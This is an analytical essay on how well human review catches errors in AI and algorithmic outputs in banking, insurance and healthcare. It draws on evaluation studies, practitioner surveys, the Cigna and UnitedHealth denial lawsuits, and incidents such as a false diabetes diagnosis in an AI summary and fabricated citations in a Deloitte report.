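| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausible link to a known type of mule behaviour | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable in the analyst's own write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
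| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, the fastest and most accurate of the three. The models' most common errors were exaggerating a feature's contribution to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. In daily use, the explanations do not receive a response score. The prompt forbids speculation, and staff rate the explanations from time to time.

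All 20 test alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test can't show what the model writes about the innocent customers who make up about 11% of the alerts. The prompt asks for red flags, with reasons and evidence, and a fluent model can probably find some for almost anyone. Analysts said that the explanations help them judge whether an alert is plausible before they start a full investigation. This saves time, but it also lets the explanation influence how thoroughly they investigate, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A bank could test for this by giving analysts some alerts about customers it has already cleared, half of them without the explanation.

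Reports from the United States are less specific. Verafin, which sells software to fight financial crime, states that First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) halved the time it spends on sanctions alerts and on in-depth checks of risky customers. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) attributes the same figure to the bank, so the two accounts are not independent. The software gathers information that investigators used to collect from several systems, and a large saving in that work is believable. But the time per alert would also fall if investigators read less. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), published earlier the same month as the FNBO article, reported that bank leaders had started to worry about staff who miss mistakes because the model is usually right.

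### Credit memos and other documents

*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in companies, covers a system that drafts credit memos. An analyst uploads filings, research and financial figures. The software drafts one of the memo's 13 sections with citations, the analyst edits it, and an automatic check compares the draft with the lender's credit policy. People graded the output of two models against thresholds agreed in advance, and both models passed. Which model is better depends on whether the lender cares more about unsupported statements or missed policy items, and under the framework the lender decides this before seeing the results. For a different use, *EnterpriseVal* dropped a plan to rely on a model to score its own hallucinations.

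Many investment memos can contain an error even when few of their claims are wrong. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies and compared 77,272 claims in them with official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.2–1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

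The memos averaged about 54 claims each. About four in ten memos contained a false claim, compared with the roughly 47–62% expected if errors were spread at random, so the errors cluster somewhat. A memo with one false claim out of 54 gets a grounding score of 0.98, which passes almost any threshold a bank might set. If the bank instead sends every memo with a failed claim to a reviewer, the reviewer would have to read about four in ten memos, even if the check were perfect. It would be better to send the reviewer only the failed claims, as CARE does with sentences in medical summaries.

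Software can also do most of the reviewing. Dasgupta and Shankar (2025), in *AI Agents-as-Judge*, present a prototype from the consultancy Accenture that splits a business document into sections and has separate agents check the template, facts, terminology, repetition and completeness. An agent returns a score from 1 to 5 and a list of what is missing. A person must check a section if it is very important and the agents can't handle it, or if their confidence is low. The prototype and human reviewers both examined 50 documents of five to seven pages:

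| | AI agents | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on facts | 86% | 98% |
| Consistency | 99% | 92% |
| Error rate | 2% | 4% |
| Agreement with human experts | 95% | – |
| Time per document | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes |

These figures are hard to reconcile. If people are right 98% of the time and the agents agree with them 95% of the time, the agents must be right at least 93% of the time, but the table lists 86%. An error rate of 2% doesn't fit that accuracy either. The measures probably count different things. The paper uses "consistency" to mean both getting the same result on repeated runs and handling contradictions within a document. An agent that makes the same mistake every time would get a perfect score on the first.

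The agents were much faster than people, better at checking consistency and worse at checking facts, and that broad pattern is still plausible. A bank could use them to find credit memos that give two different revenue figures, then have an analyst look up which figure is right. The time saved depends on how often the agents refer a document to a person. If one document in four also needed a full human review, the average combined agent and human time would rise from 2.5 to 10 minutes per document.

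### Insurance claims

Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, used a language model to turn claims files into data for actuaries, who estimate what an insurer will have to pay. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, funded the work. The model reads each document on its own and extracts facts such as the type of injury, with a confidence score and a reason. A second step combines the documents. When they conflict, it gives the most weight to settlement notes and the least to phone calls, and more weight to recent documents than to old ones.

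Two pharmacists rated the results for 20 claims on ten qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were 4.01 and 4.22. Both also gave a fair number of low ratings. Their standard deviations were 1.14 and 1.25, and could not have exceeded about 1.0 if neither had ever given less than a 3. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. Their ratings differed by at least two points in 38 of 200 cases, which a third reviewer settled without seeing the first two ratings. About 60% of the disagreements concerned borderline categories, such as whether an injury was moderate or major.

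The study also compared the model's confidence with the experts' assessments:

| Model's confidence | Agreement with experts | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | More than 95% | Can go through without review |
| 0.70–0.85 | About 85% | Depends on the insurer's risk tolerance |
| Below 0.70 | Not stated | Manual review |

Lieberthal and colleagues consider this good calibration, and the bands are at least in the right order. But the test covered only 280 values (14 variables for each of 20 claims), so the figures for each band are rough. The reviewers also judged the model's answers without first working out their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The files were synthetic, too. A language model wrote most of the documents the tested model read, and they had none of the bad scans and odd abbreviations of real files.

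The effect of the remaining errors depends on how the insurer uses the data. When actuaries estimate the total cost of many claims, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. In a test on 420 synthetic claims, sorting them by the severity the model assigned reduced the error in estimated future costs from 6.5% to 4.0%. But the planned variables also include fraud risk. If an insurer used that label to decide whose claims to investigate, mistakes about different customers would not cancel out.

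Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a language model on millions of past warranty claims to recommend a repair or other remedy to the claims adjuster. They evaluated it with human graders and with automated measures of how closely its recommendations matched the reference text in meaning. Research from the British financial regulator suggests that such measures, though cheap, are a poor replacement for graders.

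### Financial guidance and customer service

The FCA tested whether language models could explain financial terms in simple language (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, *Money Talks*, 2025). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 defined 241 terms in response to three kinds of prompt. Two FCA staff members rated each set of definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, misinformation, jargon and the quality of the example. Software measured readability and how close the text was in meaning to a definition written by a person.

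Ahmed and colleagues report in their research note that over 90% of responses scored 4 or 5 on all the criteria, but the detailed results in the annexes are more mixed. With one prompt, only 82% of GPT-4's definitions scored that high for accuracy, and with another, only 73% of GPT-3.5's did for jargon. The models made the text much simpler. The human-written definitions suited readers aged 14 to 16, while GPT-4's best suited readers aged 9 or 10. Some of the models' definitions were childish or wrong as a result, such as one implying that the money from a debit card is magic.

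The automated measures had almost no relationship with the staff's overall ratings. Closeness to the reference definition did go along with higher accuracy ratings, but the staff had the reference in front of them when they rated. Ahmed and colleagues picked out 49 definitions on which people and software clearly disagreed:

| Staff rating | Automated result | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| High | Meaning far from the reference | 15 |
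| High | Harder to read than the reference | 21 |
| Low | Meaning close to the reference | 6 |
| Low | Much easier to read than the reference | 7 |

A firm that used these measures as response scores would send the first two groups to a reviewer unnecessarily and release the other two without review. The staff also made mistakes, and some gave high marks to definitions that explained jargon with more jargon, a problem experts may not notice.

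In a second test, members of the public chose a savings account for an imaginary customer who could put aside £200 a month. Some read human-written questions and answers, some could also open a chatbot, and some had only the chatbot. A language model wrote the chatbot's answers, and the researchers checked them for accuracy and relevance beforehand. People with only the chatbot still chose the right account less often, even if they used it a lot. They could pick only from a fixed set of questions, so a more flexible chatbot might have helped more. But the result shows that checking a text for accuracy doesn't establish that it helps the customer. Asking customers for their opinion doesn't establish this either, since people who had the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

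Morgan Stanley, the US bank, also had experts grade outputs before release. According to OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, financial advisers and prompt engineers graded summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the bank used the grades to improve its prompts. It ran a fixed set of sample questions every day to detect new weaknesses, a sensible precaution in case a model update made answers worse. One of its tools turns recorded client meetings into notes and draft follow-up messages, which the adviser reviews and edits before use.

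OpenAI supplies the models, and the article reads like an advertisement. It reports that over 98% of adviser teams use the bank's assistant, but gives no grades, error rates or edit rates. An adviser who attended the meeting is well placed to correct the notes, like a doctor who signs a note about her own consultation, but it is not known whether advisers make such corrections.

Customer service leaves less time for review because customers expect immediate answers. At Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with over 100 million users, AI agents answer customers directly. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta and Tang, 2026) describes how people help improve the prompts while LLM judges grade the answers. The bank measured how well the judges agree with other raters, and found that results in simulated conversations strongly correlated with results in live ones. On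 most tasks, customers were nearly as satisfied with the AI as with expert staff. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of whether a card arrived, but a weak measure of whether an explanation of loan interest was correct, because customers who need the explanation usually can't tell if it is wrong.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and decides where to send them. Its key decision is when to hand over to a person, and its precision and recall for handoffs were both above 90%. At a recall of 92%, 80 of every 1,000 customers who needed a person would not get one, and they may be the least able to insist. Automated grades matched human ones in 76–92% of cases for objective criteria, but only about 60% for qualities such as empathy. It would therefore be unwise for a service that deals with people in distress to leave the grading of tone to an automated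 judge.

### What happens when loan officers override a model

None of these accounts tracks human overrides over multiple years. Research on statistical credit models does, but those are not language models and produce a score instead of text. Credit decisions are also easier to check than most drafted text, because the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid.

Martin Brown and colleagues studied small-business lending at nine Swiss banks in *Information or Insurance?* (2012). The banks used the same rating model, and loan officers could adjust its results. The officers tended to raise a client's rating when the model's result had worsened and lower it when the result had improved. If these adjustments had reflected information missing from the model, they should have predicted which loans would go bad, but they did so only to a limited extent. The officers seem to have been partly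 protecting their clients from changes in loan terms.

Staff can still influence a score that they have no power to override. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl examined a bank that based its lending decisions on the score alone and rewarded officers for the volume of loans. When an application fell short, officers often changed the data and entered it again until it passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. A bank that scores language-model responses could have the same problem if staff can reword a draft and rescore it until it clears the threshold, so it should log every attempt.

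Discretion can also help. *Machine + Man* (2020), by Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta, reports a field experiment in which some lenders could adjust a model's recommendation with a slider. Those lenders did better than lenders who could not. As in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, one can learn little from the number of overrides without comparing the overrides with outcomes.

Even in lending, that comparison works only for applicants the officers approve. If they approve 100 applicants whom the model would have refused, and 12 default where the model predicted 20, the officers evidently knew something useful. But if they refuse 100 applicants whom the model would have approved, nobody finds out how many would have repaid. The bank's investigator faces a similar problem when she closes an alert. If the import company was laundering money after all, the bank may never find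 out, and her decision will stay in the log as correct.

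## Surveys, lawsuits and failures

A log can record that an investigator closed an alert, but not whether she had time to read the file or felt pressure to agree with the software. Researchers can ask her in a survey, though people may overstate how carefully they check. Lawsuits and news investigations sometimes reveal internal documents that a company would not have published. Because lawsuits and investigations concentrate on cases where something seems to have gone wrong, they can show how review fails but not how often.

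### What practitioners report

For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues invited 315 staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, to take a survey on generative AI in clinical documentation. They analysed 126 responses from physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists. Of these respondents, 56 used AI at least weekly to draft, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents, mostly discharge summaries and referral or discharge letters. Nearly all 56 used ChatGPT, a consumer product that doesn't score its responses or use a score threshold to route them for review, so the user was probably the only check on most drafts.

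| Regular users' answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of outputs checked line by line | 70.3% |
| Had met at least one clinically relevant error | 64.3% |
| Average share checked by those who had met an error | 74.1% |
| Average share checked by those who had not | 63.5% |
| Average time saved per day, by their own estimate | 26 minutes |

The 70.3% is an average across people whose checking habits differed widely, not the share of staff who check everything. An error was clinically relevant if, left uncorrected in the record, it could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. Users could report only the errors they noticed, so more than 64.3% of them may have received one.

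The survey found that users who had encountered an error checked more. The experience may have made them more careful, or they may have found errors because they already checked more. Users who trusted AI more checked less (correlation −0.31), but again, the survey can't establish which came first. Some users may also have skimmed routine passages to concentrate on risky ones, which would be a reasonable use of limited time.

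A reviewer can check a draft line by line without comparing it with the record. A nurse could read every line of the ibuprofen reply this way and find nothing wrong. Stoiacovici and colleagues therefore recommend checking drafts against their sources. Only about one in five respondents knew of any guidance from their institution on using these tools.

The best-known survey in finance, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), asked firms rather than reviewers and found that 75% of firms used AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses the survey's figures and notes that the two regulators are working on an update. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, which means the software makes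 some decisions alone but should involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous.

These figures cover how firms designed their systems, not what people do when the software refers a decision to them. They also count use cases rather than decisions. A fraud filter that blocks a million payments counts the same as a tool that helps with ten loans a month, so the fully autonomous 2% of use cases could account for a much larger share of decisions. Most of the use cases didn't involve language models, since foundation models, the category that includes them, made up 17%.

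Neither survey asked reviewers how many minutes they get per item or whether anyone pushes them to approve. One doctor's account suggests how some might have answered. Debby Day worked for Cigna, a large US health insurer, for nearly 15 years. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that she kept finding errors in files that the company's nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. The mistake would almost certainly have led to a denial if Day hadn't fixed it.

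Cigna tracked the time its doctors spent on cases. Day, one of those doctors, said her managers put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. Her account is one side of a dispute with her employer, and the files she reviewed were prepared by people, not software. But her job was much like reviewing AI drafts, and a speed target would penalise her for making the corrections that make review worthwhile.

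### Signing denials in bulk

The best-known allegation that human review was only nominal concerns Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". PxDx, which is not a language model, compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis codes that Cigna's policies accept for it, and sends claims that don't match to a company doctor for sign-off.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) used internal documents and interviews with former Cigna officials to report that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment without reading the claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in one month. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. They would have taken 10,000 hours if the doctors had spent two minutes on each, as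 the reviewers in the invented hospital group did.

Cigna disputes much of this:

| Question | Reporters and plaintiffs | Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| What is PxDx? | An algorithm that decides claims | A simple review process, not AI or an algorithm |
| What does the doctor examine? | No patient records | The procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information |
| How long does it take? | 1.2 seconds on average | The figure is inaccurate |
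| What happens to patients? | They get unexpected bills | They have already had the treatment, and most pay nothing extra |

Cigna argues that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services and that its doctors can rely on evidence-based policies instead of researching each claim from scratch. The company's position appears in its formal answer to the lawsuit (Cigna, 2025), the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), and a statement to Hilton in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025).

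The company's last argument is somewhat persuasive. If a policy lists the diagnoses that justify a blood test and the claim shows a different one, a doctor may have little to decide. But then her signature adds almost nothing, and the company is in effect arguing that these claims don't need a doctor. Her review would matter most in unusual cases, such as when the treating physician entered an incomplete code, and she would need the patient's record to recognise them.

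On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the California lawsuit and let the rest continue. Three of the six named plaintiffs lost their claims because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases. The other three could pursue a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, and two of them could also pursue one for unfair competition. Under the health plan, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", in the judge's words. He found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language.

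At this stage a judge mostly has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) states that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It proposes giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, so the 1.2-second figure will probably stay contested for at least another year. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

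### Reviewers with a target to meet

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns reviewers' authority more than their time. The company's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which is not a language model. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, 2026).

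InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which reported that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, or less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the goal applied to averages, staff could still have extended some stays, but only by shortening others. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this is accurate, a reviewer who read the whole record and concluded that a patient needed another week could still have had good reason not to act on that conclusion.

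UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for informing providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The 90% error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, out of 100,000 patients with a denial, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may be far below 90%, though the number of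 wrong denials could still be far above 180.

The surviving claims rest on the insurer's own documents, in which it told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over material on the design goals of nH Predict, the evaluation and pay of the staff who recommended how much care to cover, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. Their absence matters little for judging the human review, because targets and training materials are better evidence of whether staff were free to disagree.

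The order also cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all the allegations. The court had not certified a class by then. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may have slipped, because the court's September *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose further extensions.

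### Two AI-assisted texts that passed review

Failures of AI-written text usually become public only when somebody outside the organisation notices. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a London patient was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. After he went to hospital with tonsillitis, Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, summarised the visit for his general practice and listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also gave an invented address for the hospital, on "Care Road" in "Health City".

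According to the practice's representative, a staff member reviewing the text had noticed the mistakes and started to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version. The faulty text entered the record, and the diabetes entry led to the invitation. The practice called this a one-off case of human error. Anima pointed out that its product requires a person to review every document before filing it.

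A grounding check could have flagged the diabetes diagnosis if it had compared the summary with the original hospital letter. The software could also have required the staff member to confirm each new diagnosis separately, so that saving the wrong version would have taken more than one slip. The patient discovered the mistake because it led to a letter to him, which would not have happened if the summary had left out a real diagnosis.

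The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan and released it in May 2025. That November, The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan cited research papers that didn't exist. Some of the false references named real researchers as authors, including one who told the site she had never written the paper.

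Deloitte Canada replied that it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them didn't affect the findings. The errors probably entered when somebody searched for sources to support a statement, and went unnoticed because nobody opened those sources. The firm's own checks missed them, and the government accepted the report without catching them. Even an expert who reads such citations carefully can miss the errors, because the names are familiar and the titles sound plausible. Looking up each title would have exposed the errors within minutes.

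Comparable cases from banks are harder to find because a false sentence in a credit memo stays inside the bank, and the law keeps suspicious-activity reports secret from the customers they describe. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that banks' reviewers do better.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

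One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on a misleading signal. A nurse who approves a faulty draft shown with a favourable response score would be in a similar position.

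The London case partly fits Elish's argument. The staff member did save the wrong version, so "human error" is accurate, but that explanation covers only the last of several failures and leaves out the software that generated the false diagnoses. An organisation that accepts it will probably remind staff to be careful and leave the software unchanged.

However, reviewers are sometimes careless even when they have the time, information and authority they need. Treating every reviewer as unfairly blamed for a system's failure would excuse the careless ones. A fair test is whether a competent colleague would probably have caught the error in the same conditions. In Biro's experiment with patient messages, most physicians missed each planted error, which suggests that blaming any one of them would achieve little.

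Ben Green criticizes the policies that call for human oversight of algorithms. Most of those he examined restrict decisions made without any human, stress that staff may override the software, or demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and that the public should have a say in the decision.

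The insurance lawsuits complicate this argument. Both insurers had promised in writing that medical staff would make the decisions, and those promises are a large part of what patients can now sue over. If the insurers had written that software might decide, some of the claims would have failed at the start. A promise of human review can expose a poor system as well as legitimise it. But both lawsuits date from 2023 and neither is near a verdict. An insurer could also respond by rewriting its documents instead of improving its reviews.

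Supporters of named accountability, the principle behind Britain's Senior Managers Regime, can answer both Elish and Green. The executive who sets the reviewers' workload can hire staff, lower the routing threshold or stop using the software, and being named as accountable would give them a personal reason to do so. Losing money can have a similar effect on a firm. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained AI-generated errors, including references to works that didn't exist. It is too early to tell whether such repayments lead consultancies to check their sources better, and the Canadian plan had already been published when Deloitte agreed to this one.

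This answer seems right about who should be responsible, but the incentive works only if errors are discovered. Suppose a wrong denial costs an insurer $2,000 if the patient appeals and nothing otherwise. If 0.2% of patients appeal, as the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges, a wrong denial costs the insurer $4 on average. Reviewing each denial for $4 would not save the insurer money, even if every denial were wrong and the reviewers caught every error. An executive accountable only for the insurer's own costs would have no financial reason to fund the reviews.

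If auditors examine a random 5% of denials and the insurer must pay $2,000 for each wrong one they find, the insurer's average cost per wrong denial rises to about $104. Review then pays for itself once reviewers correct more than about 4% of the denials they see, for example if 8% are wrong and reviewers catch half.
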